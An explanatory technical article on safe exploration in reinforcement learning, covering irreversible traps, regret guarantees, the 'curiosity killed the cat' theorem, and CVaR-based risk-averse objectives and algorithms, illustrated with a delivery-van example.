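# Risk-sensitive and pessimistic exploration under unknown unknowns

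## Why can ordinary exploration do lasting harm?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over time shifts towards whatever has scored well. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. Some of these actions do permanent damage, and the agent often cannot tell beforehand which ones will. Risk-sensitive and pessimistic methods are meant to make exploration more cautious. Some optimise the agent's worst outcomes instead of its average one. Others plan for the worst of several worlds that are plausible given the evidence, or hand control to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose the action in the agent's place. All of them raise the questions of how much the caution slows learning and whether a cautious agent ever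 becomes good at its job.

### The parts of a learning agent

At each step, a driverless delivery van is in some *state* (its position, its speed, the road ahead), takes an *action* (brake, turn left) and receives a *reward*, say one point per parcel delivered. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the total reward it earns on average from a given state onwards.

An agent usually gives less weight to distant rewards. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. The factor also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, about 1/(1−γ) steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives the van a horizon of two seconds. Such a short-sighted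 agent has little reason to avoid a permanent loss, even one it foresees perfectly. At γ = 0.95, losing one point per step forever weighs the same as losing twenty points now, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20.

The standard mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that knew these probabilities could calculate the best policy. Usually it does not know them, so it works with *world-models*, hypotheses that each give the probability of every observation and reward, given the history so far and the action taken. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns each world-model a share of belief. After each observation, it multiplies each model's share by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the shares so they sum to 1. The new shares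 are the *posterior*. For example, if two models start with equal shares, and one gives a skid a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.3, a single skid raises the second model's share from 0.5 to 0.75.

*Regret* is the reward that a reference policy, normally the best one, would have collected minus the reward that the agent actually collected while learning. Some regret is unavoidable, so theorists ask how fast it grows with the number of steps T. If it grows more slowly than T (*sublinear* regret), the average regret per step goes to zero and the agent has, in a reasonable sense, learned its task.

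### Why novelty attracts a learner

An agent that always repeats the action with the best record so far can get stuck. Suppose the van's first trip through a tunnel runs into a traffic jam. The ring road now looks better, so the van never enters the tunnel again and never corrects its low estimate of it. To avoid this, an agent sometimes has to try actions that look worse. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) points out that doing so gives up reward available now and risks leading the agent into a trap, a situation with poor reward from which it can never return.

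The best-known recipe for exploring goes by the name of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent scores each action by the best result that the evidence still allows, then takes the action with the top score. In the simplest version the score is the action's average reward so far plus a bonus c/√N, where N counts how often the agent has tried it. With c = 1, an action with an average of 0.6 over 100 tries scores 0.7. An action with an average of 0.3 over only four tries scores 0.8, and the agent picks it. For whole MDPs, Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe the same idea one level up: the algorithm collects all the MDPs that the data leave plausible and follows the policy that does best in the most favourable of them. (Pessimistic planning looks at the least favourable one.)

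Optimism is a good way to explore when the agent can still act on what it learns, because the agent either collects the reward it expected or finds out that its estimate was too high and lowers it. If a mistake leaves the agent unable to act on the new estimate, finding out doesn't help.

Curiosity bonuses extend the same idea to settings too large for counting by adding a bonus for novelty to each ordinary reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) computes the bonus with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the agent's experience to copy the first one's output. The second network's error is larger on screens unlike those the agent has seen, so that error serves as the bonus. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many deadly obstacles and few rewards, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared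 with 2,497 for the same algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

This kind of exploration works, but it can draw an agent toward danger. In one game that Burda and colleagues plotted, the curiosity reward spiked when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often settled into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They also let the curiosity reward continue across deaths, arguing that an agent might become too averse to risk if "game over" ended its rewards. This is sensible in a video game, where a player who dies loses only the time it takes to replay the opening.

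An agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next observation will keep watching a television showing static, which is unpredictable. When Burda and colleagues tested a bonus of this type, the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because a random element in the controls made the next screen unpredictable. Their own method avoids this older problem by having the agent predict the output of a fixed network, which involves no chance. This stops the agent from chasing noise, but it does not keep it away from hazards, because the agent still earns the full bonus for a hazard it has rarely met.

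### What the usual guarantees rest on

Proofs that optimistic algorithms achieve sublinear regret depend on limiting the harm a mistake can do. Some assume that the agent is reset to a starting state every H steps, so a van that drives into a river loses at most the reward from the rest of one episode. In others, the agent and the reference policy are scored on the same sequence of situations, with bounded losses, so a bad choice loses at most one step's reward and doesn't affect later situations.

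Where there are no resets, theorists require a way back. Osband and Van Roy list several versions of the requirement. In a *communicating* MDP, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. An *ergodic* MDP, in their usage, is stricter: every policy gets everywhere eventually. (Many writers on safety use "ergodic" loosely for the weaker condition.) The length of the way back then enters the bound. For an optimistic algorithm named UCRL2, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, quote a regret of order

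DS√(AT)

up to logarithmic factors, with S states, A actions and *diameter* D, the average number of steps that the longest necessary trip between two states takes by the quickest route. Running the agent a hundred times longer multiplies this bound by only ten, so the loss per step falls tenfold. But put one trap into the MDP and D becomes infinite, at which point the bound no longer limits anything. Fruit and colleagues tighten the formula for a variant of the algorithm, and D remains in it. It is also there in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), where a simple ceiling on the regret that no good learner can escape grows with the cube of the diameter.

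Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), observed that algorithms can simply favour rarely visited states because they assume there is a way back from every state, and that most physical systems would break before such exploration got very far. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy writes that most approaches with theoretical guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept numerous fatal mistakes during training. Accepting fatal mistakes is reasonable in a simulator but not for a van on a public road.

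### Heaven or Hell

A three-state MDP from Osband and Van Roy shows why theorists cannot just drop the assumption. The agent starts at a fork with two actions. One leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0. The agent can never leave either state. It knows all of this except which action leads where.

If the agent takes action 1 with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1−p)T when heaven lies behind action 1 and pT when it lies behind action 2. These add up to T, so in at least one of the two worlds the expected regret is at least T/2. Flipping a fair coin minimizes the worst-case expected regret, but the agent still loses half of the available reward on average. No algorithm can do better, because the agent has no data before it chooses. A single observation would show which action leads to heaven, but the agent can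 only make it after choosing, when it is too late to use.

Waiting does not help either. If a third action keeps the agent at the fork and gives a reward of ½ per step, an agent that waits forever loses T/2 in both worlds, and one that jumps still loses T/2 on average. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe this dilemma in general terms in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

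Any positive result has to bring in something from outside the original problem. Plaut and colleagues classify the options researchers have used. Besides resets and ways back, a designer can give the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of forbidden actions or one policy known to be safe, or a mentor to ask. A less obvious option is to change the standard of success and compare the agent only with the best that anyone could do *from where it now stands*. By that standard, an agent in hell has no regret, since every action there is equally bad.

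### An agent that must try everything

Even this last standard, lax as it sounds, can lead to lasting harm. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to meet it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues allow the environment to be any process whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. They don't assume that it is an MDP or that it resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, as do values after scaling. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between the best achievable value from its present history and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero with probability 1. For the *weak* version, only the gap's average over time has to shrink to zero.

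The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value approaching 1, meaning near-maximal reward from then on. Maximal rewards may still occur occasionally, even infinitely often. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event is accessible if recognisable opportunities keep recurring in which some fixed, computable plan of k steps would bring it about with probability at least ε. The same result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the opportunities must recur with a positive frequency. Since the event can be the agent's own destruction, the agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or reach a point after which its destruction is inaccessible in this sense.

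The proof uses a result called the Try Everything Lemma. Suppose the van has driven across a frozen lake n times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the lake. Consider a rival environment that matches the real one exactly, except that crossing number n+1 earns maximal reward forever after. This rival is implausible but computable, and the van never observes any evidence against it because it never makes that crossing. In the rival environment, the best available value is 1 every time the van reaches the shore. The van's own value stays below 1 by a margin that does not vanish, which contradicts the guarantee that the van is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The van must therefore cross again, and by the same argument it must cross infinitely many times.

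The chances of surviving each crossing multiply, so if each crossing destroys the van with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n separate crossings is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that limit is about 37% after a thousand crossings and less than one in 20,000 after ten thousand.

The result gives no timescale, and an agent might reach the end of its useful life long before the fatal trial. "Incapacitated" is also a loaded word for an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues defend it by arguing that an advanced agent in the real world, like a person, would have to lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself, though they grant that the label does not suit a chess program. The main objection is to the demand for optimality in *every* computable environment. The theorem does not apply to an agent whose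 designers can rule out the absurd environments in advance. It is unclear whether anyone can do that for an agent acting in the real world, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that such an agent's surroundings resemble the finite MDPs for which simpler exploration would be enough.

An agent can give up the guarantee, and a plain Bayesian agent does so without any special design. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of ½, while action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability ½ to this step never coming, and γ is 0.9. At the start, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability it assigns to the step never coming rises to 102/103, and the expected value of another try is at most about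 0.455. The agent then stops trying action 1 for good, so it would never discover a reward that begins at step 5,000.

That agent is safe from action 1, but it may miss the better option for ever. Its safety is also unreliable. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, may avoid traps or steer into them depending on its prior. They also describe optimistic agents as vulnerable to traps by construction.

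### Three ways of not knowing

Whether caution can do better depends on what the agent does not know. Suppose the van has crossed a mountain pass on tens of thousands of frosty mornings and has skidded once in every 2,000 crossings. The odds are known, but the van still cannot predict whether it will skid tomorrow. This is *outcome risk*, or aleatoric uncertainty, the chance variation that remains even when the true probabilities are known. More crossings will not reduce it. Measures such as CVaR, which averages over the worst fraction of outcomes, give the skids more weight.

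The risk on a new bridge is still uncertain after the van has crossed it ten times without a skid. If the bridge is as safe as the pass, ten clean crossings had a probability of 99.5%. If it causes a skid once in 20 crossings, they still had a probability of 60%, so they are only weak evidence against the higher risk. After a hundred clean crossings the figures would be 95% and 0.6%, and the worse hypothesis would be nearly ruled out. This uncertainty about the bridge's true risk is called *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. Until the data arrive, a pessimist can keep both hypotheses in a plausible set and plan for the worse one. But the van has to cross the bridge to gather those data. Heaven or Hell is the extreme case because it allows only one crossing.

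The underpass is flooded, but the van has never encountered standing water, and its designers wrote no rule about it. On camera, the surface looks like smooth, dark road. The van has no skid rate to consult and no rival estimates to compare, and its calculations may well show nothing unusual. An *unknown unknown* is a danger that the agent has never observed and its designers have not specified. Such dangers are the main reason to want a mentor available.

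Economists have an older distinction that partly overlaps with this one. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where we don't know this, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Ebtekar and Cohen use "Knightian uncertainty" for an agent's ignorance of regimes for which it has no learned model, so the term fits the underpass example better than the bridge example.

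The distinction between the bridge and the underpass is less firm than the examples suggest. If an agent considers every computable world-model, the flood is formally just more model uncertainty, because in one of those models smooth dark patches destroy vans. In practice, the agent may give that model such a tiny probability that it barely affects an average over all the models. Whether the van stops at the water depends on how improbable a model must be before the agent's planning ignores it.

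## How can an agent optimise for its worst outcomes?

An agent that maximises its average reward weights each outcome by its probability. If the van skids once in 2,000 frosty crossings, the loss from a skid is weighted by 1/2,000, and the van keeps using the pass if the route saves enough time on the other 1,999 trips. A designer who wants skids to count for more can change what the agent maximises without changing the probabilities. The usual replacement for the average is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

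### Value-at-risk and CVaR

An agent's *return*, X, is its total reward over one run. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the *value-at-risk* (VaR) is the τ-quantile of X, the smallest number x for which the chance of a return of x or less is at least τ. If τ is 0.1, VaR is the highest return in the worst tenth of runs, and the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average return in that tenth. At τ = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary mean, and as τ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

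Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Its mean is 4.5, so an agent that maximises the mean prefers it to a sure 3. At τ = 0.1, half of the gamble's worst tenth of outcomes are −100 and half are 10, so its CVaR is −45. The sure 3 has a CVaR of 3 at every τ, so an agent that maximises CVaR at τ = 0.1 takes it. The agent would prefer the gamble only if τ were above about 0.79.

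The VaR of the same gamble at τ = 0.1 is 10, the better of its two outcomes, because the loss is too rare to fill the worst tenth of the distribution. It would still be 10 if the loss were a million. VaR can also get worse when gambles are combined. At τ = 0.06, one gamble has a VaR of 10, but two independent copies held together have a VaR of −90, because the chance of losing at least one of them is 9.75%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, explain that critics object to VaR because the measured risk of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the risks of its parts, so VaR may fail to encourage diversification. They prove that this cannot happen with CVaR, which they call expected shortfall.

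The definition of CVaR needs some care when a single outcome has substantial probability. Acerbi and Tasche count only as much of the boundary outcome as is needed to fill the fraction τ. Averaging all returns at or below the VaR would instead give 4.5 for the gamble, which is its plain mean, because every outcome is at or below the VaR of 10. Acerbi and Tasche also show that CVaR equals the average of all the quantiles below τ, which is the form that learning algorithms use.

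Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that avoids having to locate the quantile first. They worked with financial losses and continuous distributions, and later extended the theory to lumpy ones in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. For rewards, the formula is

CVaR = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)₊] / τ }

Here b is a target, E stands for the average, and (b − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below the target, or zero if it doesn't. For the gamble with a target of 10, the average shortfall is 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, and 10 − 5.5/0.1 = −45. Other targets give lower values, such as −50 for a target of 0 and −135 for a target of 20. The target that gives the highest value is the VaR, so the calculation yields both VaR and CVaR. The formula is useful in practice because an agent can find CVaR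 by searching over one number, b, and estimating an ordinary average from samples.

### The same number as a worst case

CVaR has a second formula, its *dual form*. Imagine an adversary who can change the odds before the agent plays. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ. No factor may exceed 1/τ, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean that the adversary can bring about:

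CVaR = min over ξ of E[ξX], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/τ and E[ξ] = 1

At τ = 0.1, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. In the gamble, that raises the chance of −100 from 5% to 50% and leaves a 50% chance of receiving 10. The mean is again −45.

In this form, CVaR can be read as planning for the worst of several worlds, each a reweighting of the same distribution. The adversary can only multiply the probabilities in that distribution, so an event with probability zero stays at zero, as Godbout and Durand (2025) note in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. CVaR therefore gives no protection against a hazard that the agent's distribution leaves out. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, describe CVaR as a guard against bad outcomes once a distribution is fixed.

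### Variance, entropic and spectral measures

Investors have long measured risk by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which penalises good surprises as heavily as bad ones. The mirror image of the gamble above pays −1 with probability 0.95 and 109 with probability 0.05. It has the same mean and variance, but its CVaR at τ = 0.1 is −1 instead of −45. When returns follow a bell curve, the difference largely disappears because both tails have the same shape. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that for normally distributed losses, minimising variance and minimising CVaR select the same portfolio, provided the required average return is a binding constraint in both problems.

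The *entropic* measure, −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)], puts exponentially more weight on worse returns. λ is hard to choose by intuition. For the gamble, λ = 0.01 gives about 0.45 and λ = 0.1 gives about −70. But the measure lets an agent calculate values one step at a time, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, list several algorithms that rely on this and have regret guarantees. *Spectral* measures, the subject of *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, generalise CVaR. They average all the quantiles of the return, with weights that never increase as the outcomes get better. A designer who thinks CVaR gives too little weight to ordinary outcomes could, for instance, put half the weight on the mean and half on CVaR at 0.1, which would score the gamble at −20.25.

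### Learning the distribution of returns

A standard agent stores one number for each state and action, its estimate of the mean return. After each step, it moves that number towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This *Bellman update* is the basis of most reinforcement learning. But the agent can't tell from a mean how bad the worst tenth of returns are. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, often as a list of quantiles.

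An agent can learn a quantile of its returns by making small, unequal corrections to an estimate. To find the 0.1 quantile, it raises the estimate by 0.1 of a small step whenever a sampled return lies above it, and lowers it by 0.9 of that step whenever the return lies below. The estimate stops drifting when one return in ten falls below it, because nine small increases then cancel one large decrease. Using 0.5 for both corrections would give the median.

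The agent can get its samples before a run ends. Suppose the van turns into an icy street and receives a reward of 1, with a discount factor of 0.9. It already stores three quantiles of the future return for the state it has reached: −20, 5 and 10. Multiplying each by 0.9 and adding 1 gives −17, 5.5 and 10. The van treats these as three sampled returns for the action "turn into the icy street" and uses them to correct that action's quantiles. This *distributional* Bellman update passes the low returns from a rare disaster back from state to state without averaging them with the other returns.

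To act cautiously, the agent averages only the quantiles at levels below τ for each action and takes the action with the highest average. A fixed list of quantiles may contain few or none below a small τ. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) solved this by making the level an input to a neural network, which can then output a quantile at any level. The agent can draw random levels between 0 and τ and average the network's outputs.

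*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) later adapted the method to exploration by changing the distributional update to move some probability from the lower tail of the return to the upper tail. The agent aims for a high CVaR, but while learning it uses the older strategy of optimism and overestimates the value of what it has not yet tried.

Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that these distributional methods optimise neither the CVaR of the total return nor a CVaR recalculated at every step, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026). The agent picks each action by the CVaR of the remaining return but passes the full distribution back to earlier states, so its actions and values belong to different objectives.

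### Why the best plan can change on the way

On nine days in ten, the van drives its normal round and earns 50. On the tenth, a closed road leaves it with a choice between the gamble (10 or −100) and a sure 3. Before it sets out, the van calculates the CVaR of the day's total at τ = 0.1. The worst tenth of its days are the days with a closed road. Those days average 4.5 if it plans to gamble and 3 if it plans to take the sure 3, so gambling is the better plan.

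Then the van reaches the closed road and recalculates. From there, the gamble has a CVaR of −45, so the van takes the sure 3 and abandons its plan, even though the plan allowed for a closed road. This is called *time inconsistency*. In the dual form, the adversary in the morning calculation uses its whole factor of ten to raise the chance of a closed road from 10% to 100%, so it cannot also change the odds of the gamble. When the van recalculates at the closed road, the adversary gets a new factor of ten, which it can use on those odds.

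An agent that maximises its mean return can find the best action in the last state, then in the one before, and work backwards to the start, because an average of averages is again an average. This procedure is *dynamic programming*, and each step is a Bellman update. It fails for CVaR because a CVaR of CVaRs is not the CVaR of the total. A policy that depends only on the current state is enough to maximise the mean, but the best action for the CVaR of the total return may depend on the whole history, because the same choice matters differently after high returns than after low ones.

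### Applying CVaR at every step

An agent can avoid the inconsistency by optimising iterated CVaR instead of static CVaR. *Static* CVaR applies the measure once, to the total return, while *iterated* (or nested) CVaR applies it at every step, to that step's reward plus the CVaR of everything after it. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) describes a learner of this kind, whose target for each action is the CVaR, over possible next states, of the immediate loss plus the discounted value of the next state. With iterated CVaR, the agent can again plan by working backwards. The van plans from the start to take the sure 3 at the closed road, and it does so when it gets there.

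*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones.

Iterating makes the agent much more cautious than the level suggests. With τ = 0.1 at each step, the adversary can multiply the probability of a chain of events by up to 10 per step, so by up to 100 after two steps and 1,000 after three. If the van gambles at closed roads, the chance of ending with −100 on any given morning is 0.5%. Static CVaR weights that outcome as if its chance were 5%, and iterated CVaR as if it were 50%. Muni and colleagues note that the resulting policies are often overly conservative and harder to interpret, since the number that the agent maximises no longer describes the worst tenth of any particular set of outcomes.

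Static CVaR is easier to explain to the van's owner, but the closed road example raises a fair objection to it. Once a day is bad enough to fall wholly within the worst tenth, the static agent ignores risk for the rest of that day and maximises the plain mean. A designer might want a machine that is already in difficulty to stay careful instead. Iterated CVaR keeps the van careful on such days, but it also makes the van more cautious on every other day.

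Two other papers don't use the total return. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises the CVaR of the cost of a single period in steady, long-run operation, and *Burning RED* (2024) does the equivalent for rewards without enlarging the state. These objectives suit a machine that runs indefinitely, but they don't measure whether bad periods cluster together. If each period is a minute, two policies with the same mix of good and bad minutes score the same, even if one has all its bad minutes in a single afternoon.

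### Tracking the reward so far

To optimise static CVaR properly, an agent has to remember how the run has gone so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough for this. Their method builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which uses a target b and the average shortfall below it.

In Wang and colleagues' undiscounted version, the agent fixes a target b at the start and subtracts each reward from it, which leaves the amount it still needs. For a given starting target, it only has to minimise the average final shortfall. Because this is an ordinary average, dynamic programming works, provided that the agent treats the pair (state, remaining target) as its state. The agent then compares the possible starting targets and keeps the one with the highest b − (average shortfall)/τ. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that uses the full history can do better.

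On the morning when the road may be closed, the best starting target is 10, though any target between 10 and 50 gives the same result. At the closed road, the gamble then falls short by 5.5 on average and the sure payment of 3 falls short by 7, so the van gambles, as it planned to. If every morning instead began at the closed road, the best target would be 3. The sure payment meets that target exactly, while the gamble falls short by 5.15 on average, so the van takes the sure payment. The two cases have the same location and options and differ only in the remaining target. The van gambles when that target is above about 8.4.

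The remaining target is continuous, which makes the table of values large. Feedback is also poor because only the final shortfall counts, so the agent gets no signal until the run ends, and usually none even then. Kim and Min (2026) point out in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* that at level τ the shortfall is zero in roughly a fraction 1 − τ of runs. At τ = 0.1, about nine runs in ten carry almost no information about which action was better.

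### A popular shortcut and its flaw

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a solution that looked neater. Their agent tracks its current risk level instead of its remaining target. This level always lies between 0 and 1, so a fairly small grid of values covers it.

The idea comes from the dual form. At each step, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state by some factor ξ, and the risk level in that state becomes τξ. In the closed-road example, the adversary multiplies the closed road's probability by ten, so the risk level there rises from 0.1 to 1. At level 1, CVaR is the plain mean, and the van correctly gambles. This decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy.

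Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when the agent uses it to *choose* a policy. Their counterexample has a level of 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In state 1, the agent can take a safe action that yields 0 or a risky one that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. In state 2, it always receives 10.

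If the agent commits to the safe action, the worst half of its runs are those that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 0. If it commits to the risky action, the worst half consists of the −50s (20% of all runs) and some of the 10s (another 30%), and the CVaR is −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The shortcut is wrong because it reverses the order of the moves. The agent should commit to a policy before the adversary picks the worst reweighting for it, but in the shortcut the adversary moves first and the agent responds. If the adversary puts all the weight on state 1, the agent chooses the risky action, which has a mean of 40. If the adversary puts only 40% there, the agent chooses the safe action. The adversary does best by putting 60% on state 1, which yields 4. The two actions then tie, and an algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of the risky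 action reports a CVaR of 4 for a policy whose true CVaR is −14.

A finer grid of risk levels does not help. Hau and colleagues list published algorithms whose optimality claims this result invalidates, and note that it affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar decomposition does work for VaR, and the Bäuerle and Ott method is unaffected because it never swaps the two moves.

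Godbout and Durand later proved that the shortcut never underestimates a policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting level. They advise training a separate policy for each risk level the designer wants.

### Recent methods

With the shortcut discredited, researchers have gone back to the remaining target and tried to repair its weak feedback. Muni and colleagues do this by paying out the shortfall in instalments. Their agent tracks z, the amount by which the run is currently above or below its target, in units that grow by 1/γ per step to allow for discounting. The agent's reward for a step that pays r is

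min(0, z + r) − min(0, z)

which is the change in the shortfall that the step causes, with losses counted as negative.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the target is 0, the discount factor is 0.5 and the environment's original rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 at every later step. The first 1 gives a modified reward of 0, because there is no shortfall before or after it, but it leaves a surplus worth 2 in the units of the next step. The −3 uses up that surplus and creates a shortfall of 1, so the modified reward is −1. The shortfall is worth 2 one step later, and the final 1 halves it, for a modified reward of 1. The discounted sum is 0 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25. The older method would give the same −0.25 as a single reward at the end of the task, so it would never give it in a task that doesn't end.

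The change also fixes a defect in the older Bellman equation. If an algorithm's value estimates have to stay within fixed bounds, as they do in most practical methods, that equation's only solution is zero everywhere, which makes every action look equally good. The new equation's only solution is the correct values. Muni and colleagues still have to round z to a grid, and they prove that the resulting loss in CVaR is at most γ/(τ(1−γ)) times the grid spacing. This guarantee is weak for a far-sighted and very cautious agent. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 9,900 times the grid spacing.

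In their test, a robot crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for each crater, and noise sometimes pushes it sideways. One training run with 5,000 values of z produced policies for every risk level τ from 0.01 to 1, because changing the level changes only the starting target. Godbout and Durand's impossibility result does not apply here, because it concerns policies that track the risk level. As τ fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and at around 0.5 to 0.6 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. At low τ, its CVaR was better than that of a policy trained for the mean. The test used tables of values, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

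Kim and Min get feedback at every step in a different way. For each combination of state, remaining target and action, their agent learns the probability that the run will end at or below the target, and the average remaining return with runs that end above the target counted as zero. Subtracting the target times the probability from this average gives the negative of the average shortfall, which the agent uses to rank its actions. With a remaining target of 5, the gamble has a 5% chance of ending below the target and a counted return of −5, so it scores −5 − 0.05 × 5 = −5.25. The sure 3 is certain to end below the target but scores higher, at 3 − 5 = −2. Both quantities obey step-by-step equations in which each reward counts in proportion to the chance that the run ends in the bad tail.

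The method also addresses a problem that earlier researchers named *blindness to success*. If only the worst tenth of runs affects learning, an agent that finds a much better route may learn nothing from it and settle into an overly cautious policy. Kim and Min therefore draw the starting target at random around the current best estimate, so that the agent takes more risk in some runs than in others. They gradually reduce the randomness during training.

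| Test by Kim and Min (CVaR at τ = 0.1) | Policy trained for the mean | Predictive CVaR Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Gridworld with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the risk-neutral policy and the optimum in the tree, and half of it in the gridworld, which had only 80 squares. The learner also has to fit two functions instead of one. The proofs assume that no single value of the return has positive probability, which rules out discrete outcomes like those of the gamble.

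Neither method makes the learning itself cautious. Muni and colleagues prove that their learner converges if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. In Kim and Min's gridworld, agents that started from scratch failed to find the best routes even with random targets, and the ones that succeeded started with estimates from a risk-neutral policy. A robot in a simulator can hit obstacles thousands of times while learning a careful policy, but a van that learned this way on a real road would have the collisions its designers chose CVaR to prevent.

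## How much does aversion to bad outcomes slow learning?

An agent that maximises CVaR at τ = 0.05 maximises its average return over the worst 5% of episodes. Only about 50 of every 1,000 episodes provide data on that average, so the agent needs more experience than one that maximises average return over all episodes. The smaller τ is, the more experience it needs.

### The error of a tail average

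The gamble from the previous section pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. In 100 plays, an agent typically sees five losses, give or take two. Each extra loss lowers its estimate of the mean by 1.1 and its estimate of the CVaR at τ = 0.1 by 11. After 100 plays the agent knows the mean to within about 2.4 (one standard error), but the CVaR only to within about 24.

The general rule follows from the target formula for CVaR. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. At the best target, the shortfall is zero in at least a fraction 1 − τ of episodes, so its variance is at most τ, as Wang and colleagues point out. Averaging over N episodes leaves an error of about √(τ/N). The formula then divides by τ, which turns the error into 1/√(τN), compared with at most about 1/√N for a mean. To match the accuracy of a mean, an estimate of CVaR may need 20 times as many episodes at τ =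 0.05 and 100 times as many at τ = 0.01. (The gamble does worse than this rule suggests because its mean is unusually easy to estimate.)

No algorithm avoids the problem entirely. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0, and one fails 5% of the time and the other 4%. At τ = 0.05, the first has a CVaR of 0, because the worst 5% of its outcomes are all failures, and the second has a CVaR of 0.2. The agent has to try each action about 3,400 times before the gap between their failure rates reaches two standard errors. An agent that compared average rewards could separate two actions with success rates of 50% and 70%, which also differ by 0.2, after 46 tries of each. Wang and colleagues build their lower bound on regret from pairs like the first one.

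### Regret bounds for CVaR

CVaR regret is the difference between the best CVaR that any policy can achieve and the CVaR of the policy the agent used in each episode, summed over K episodes.

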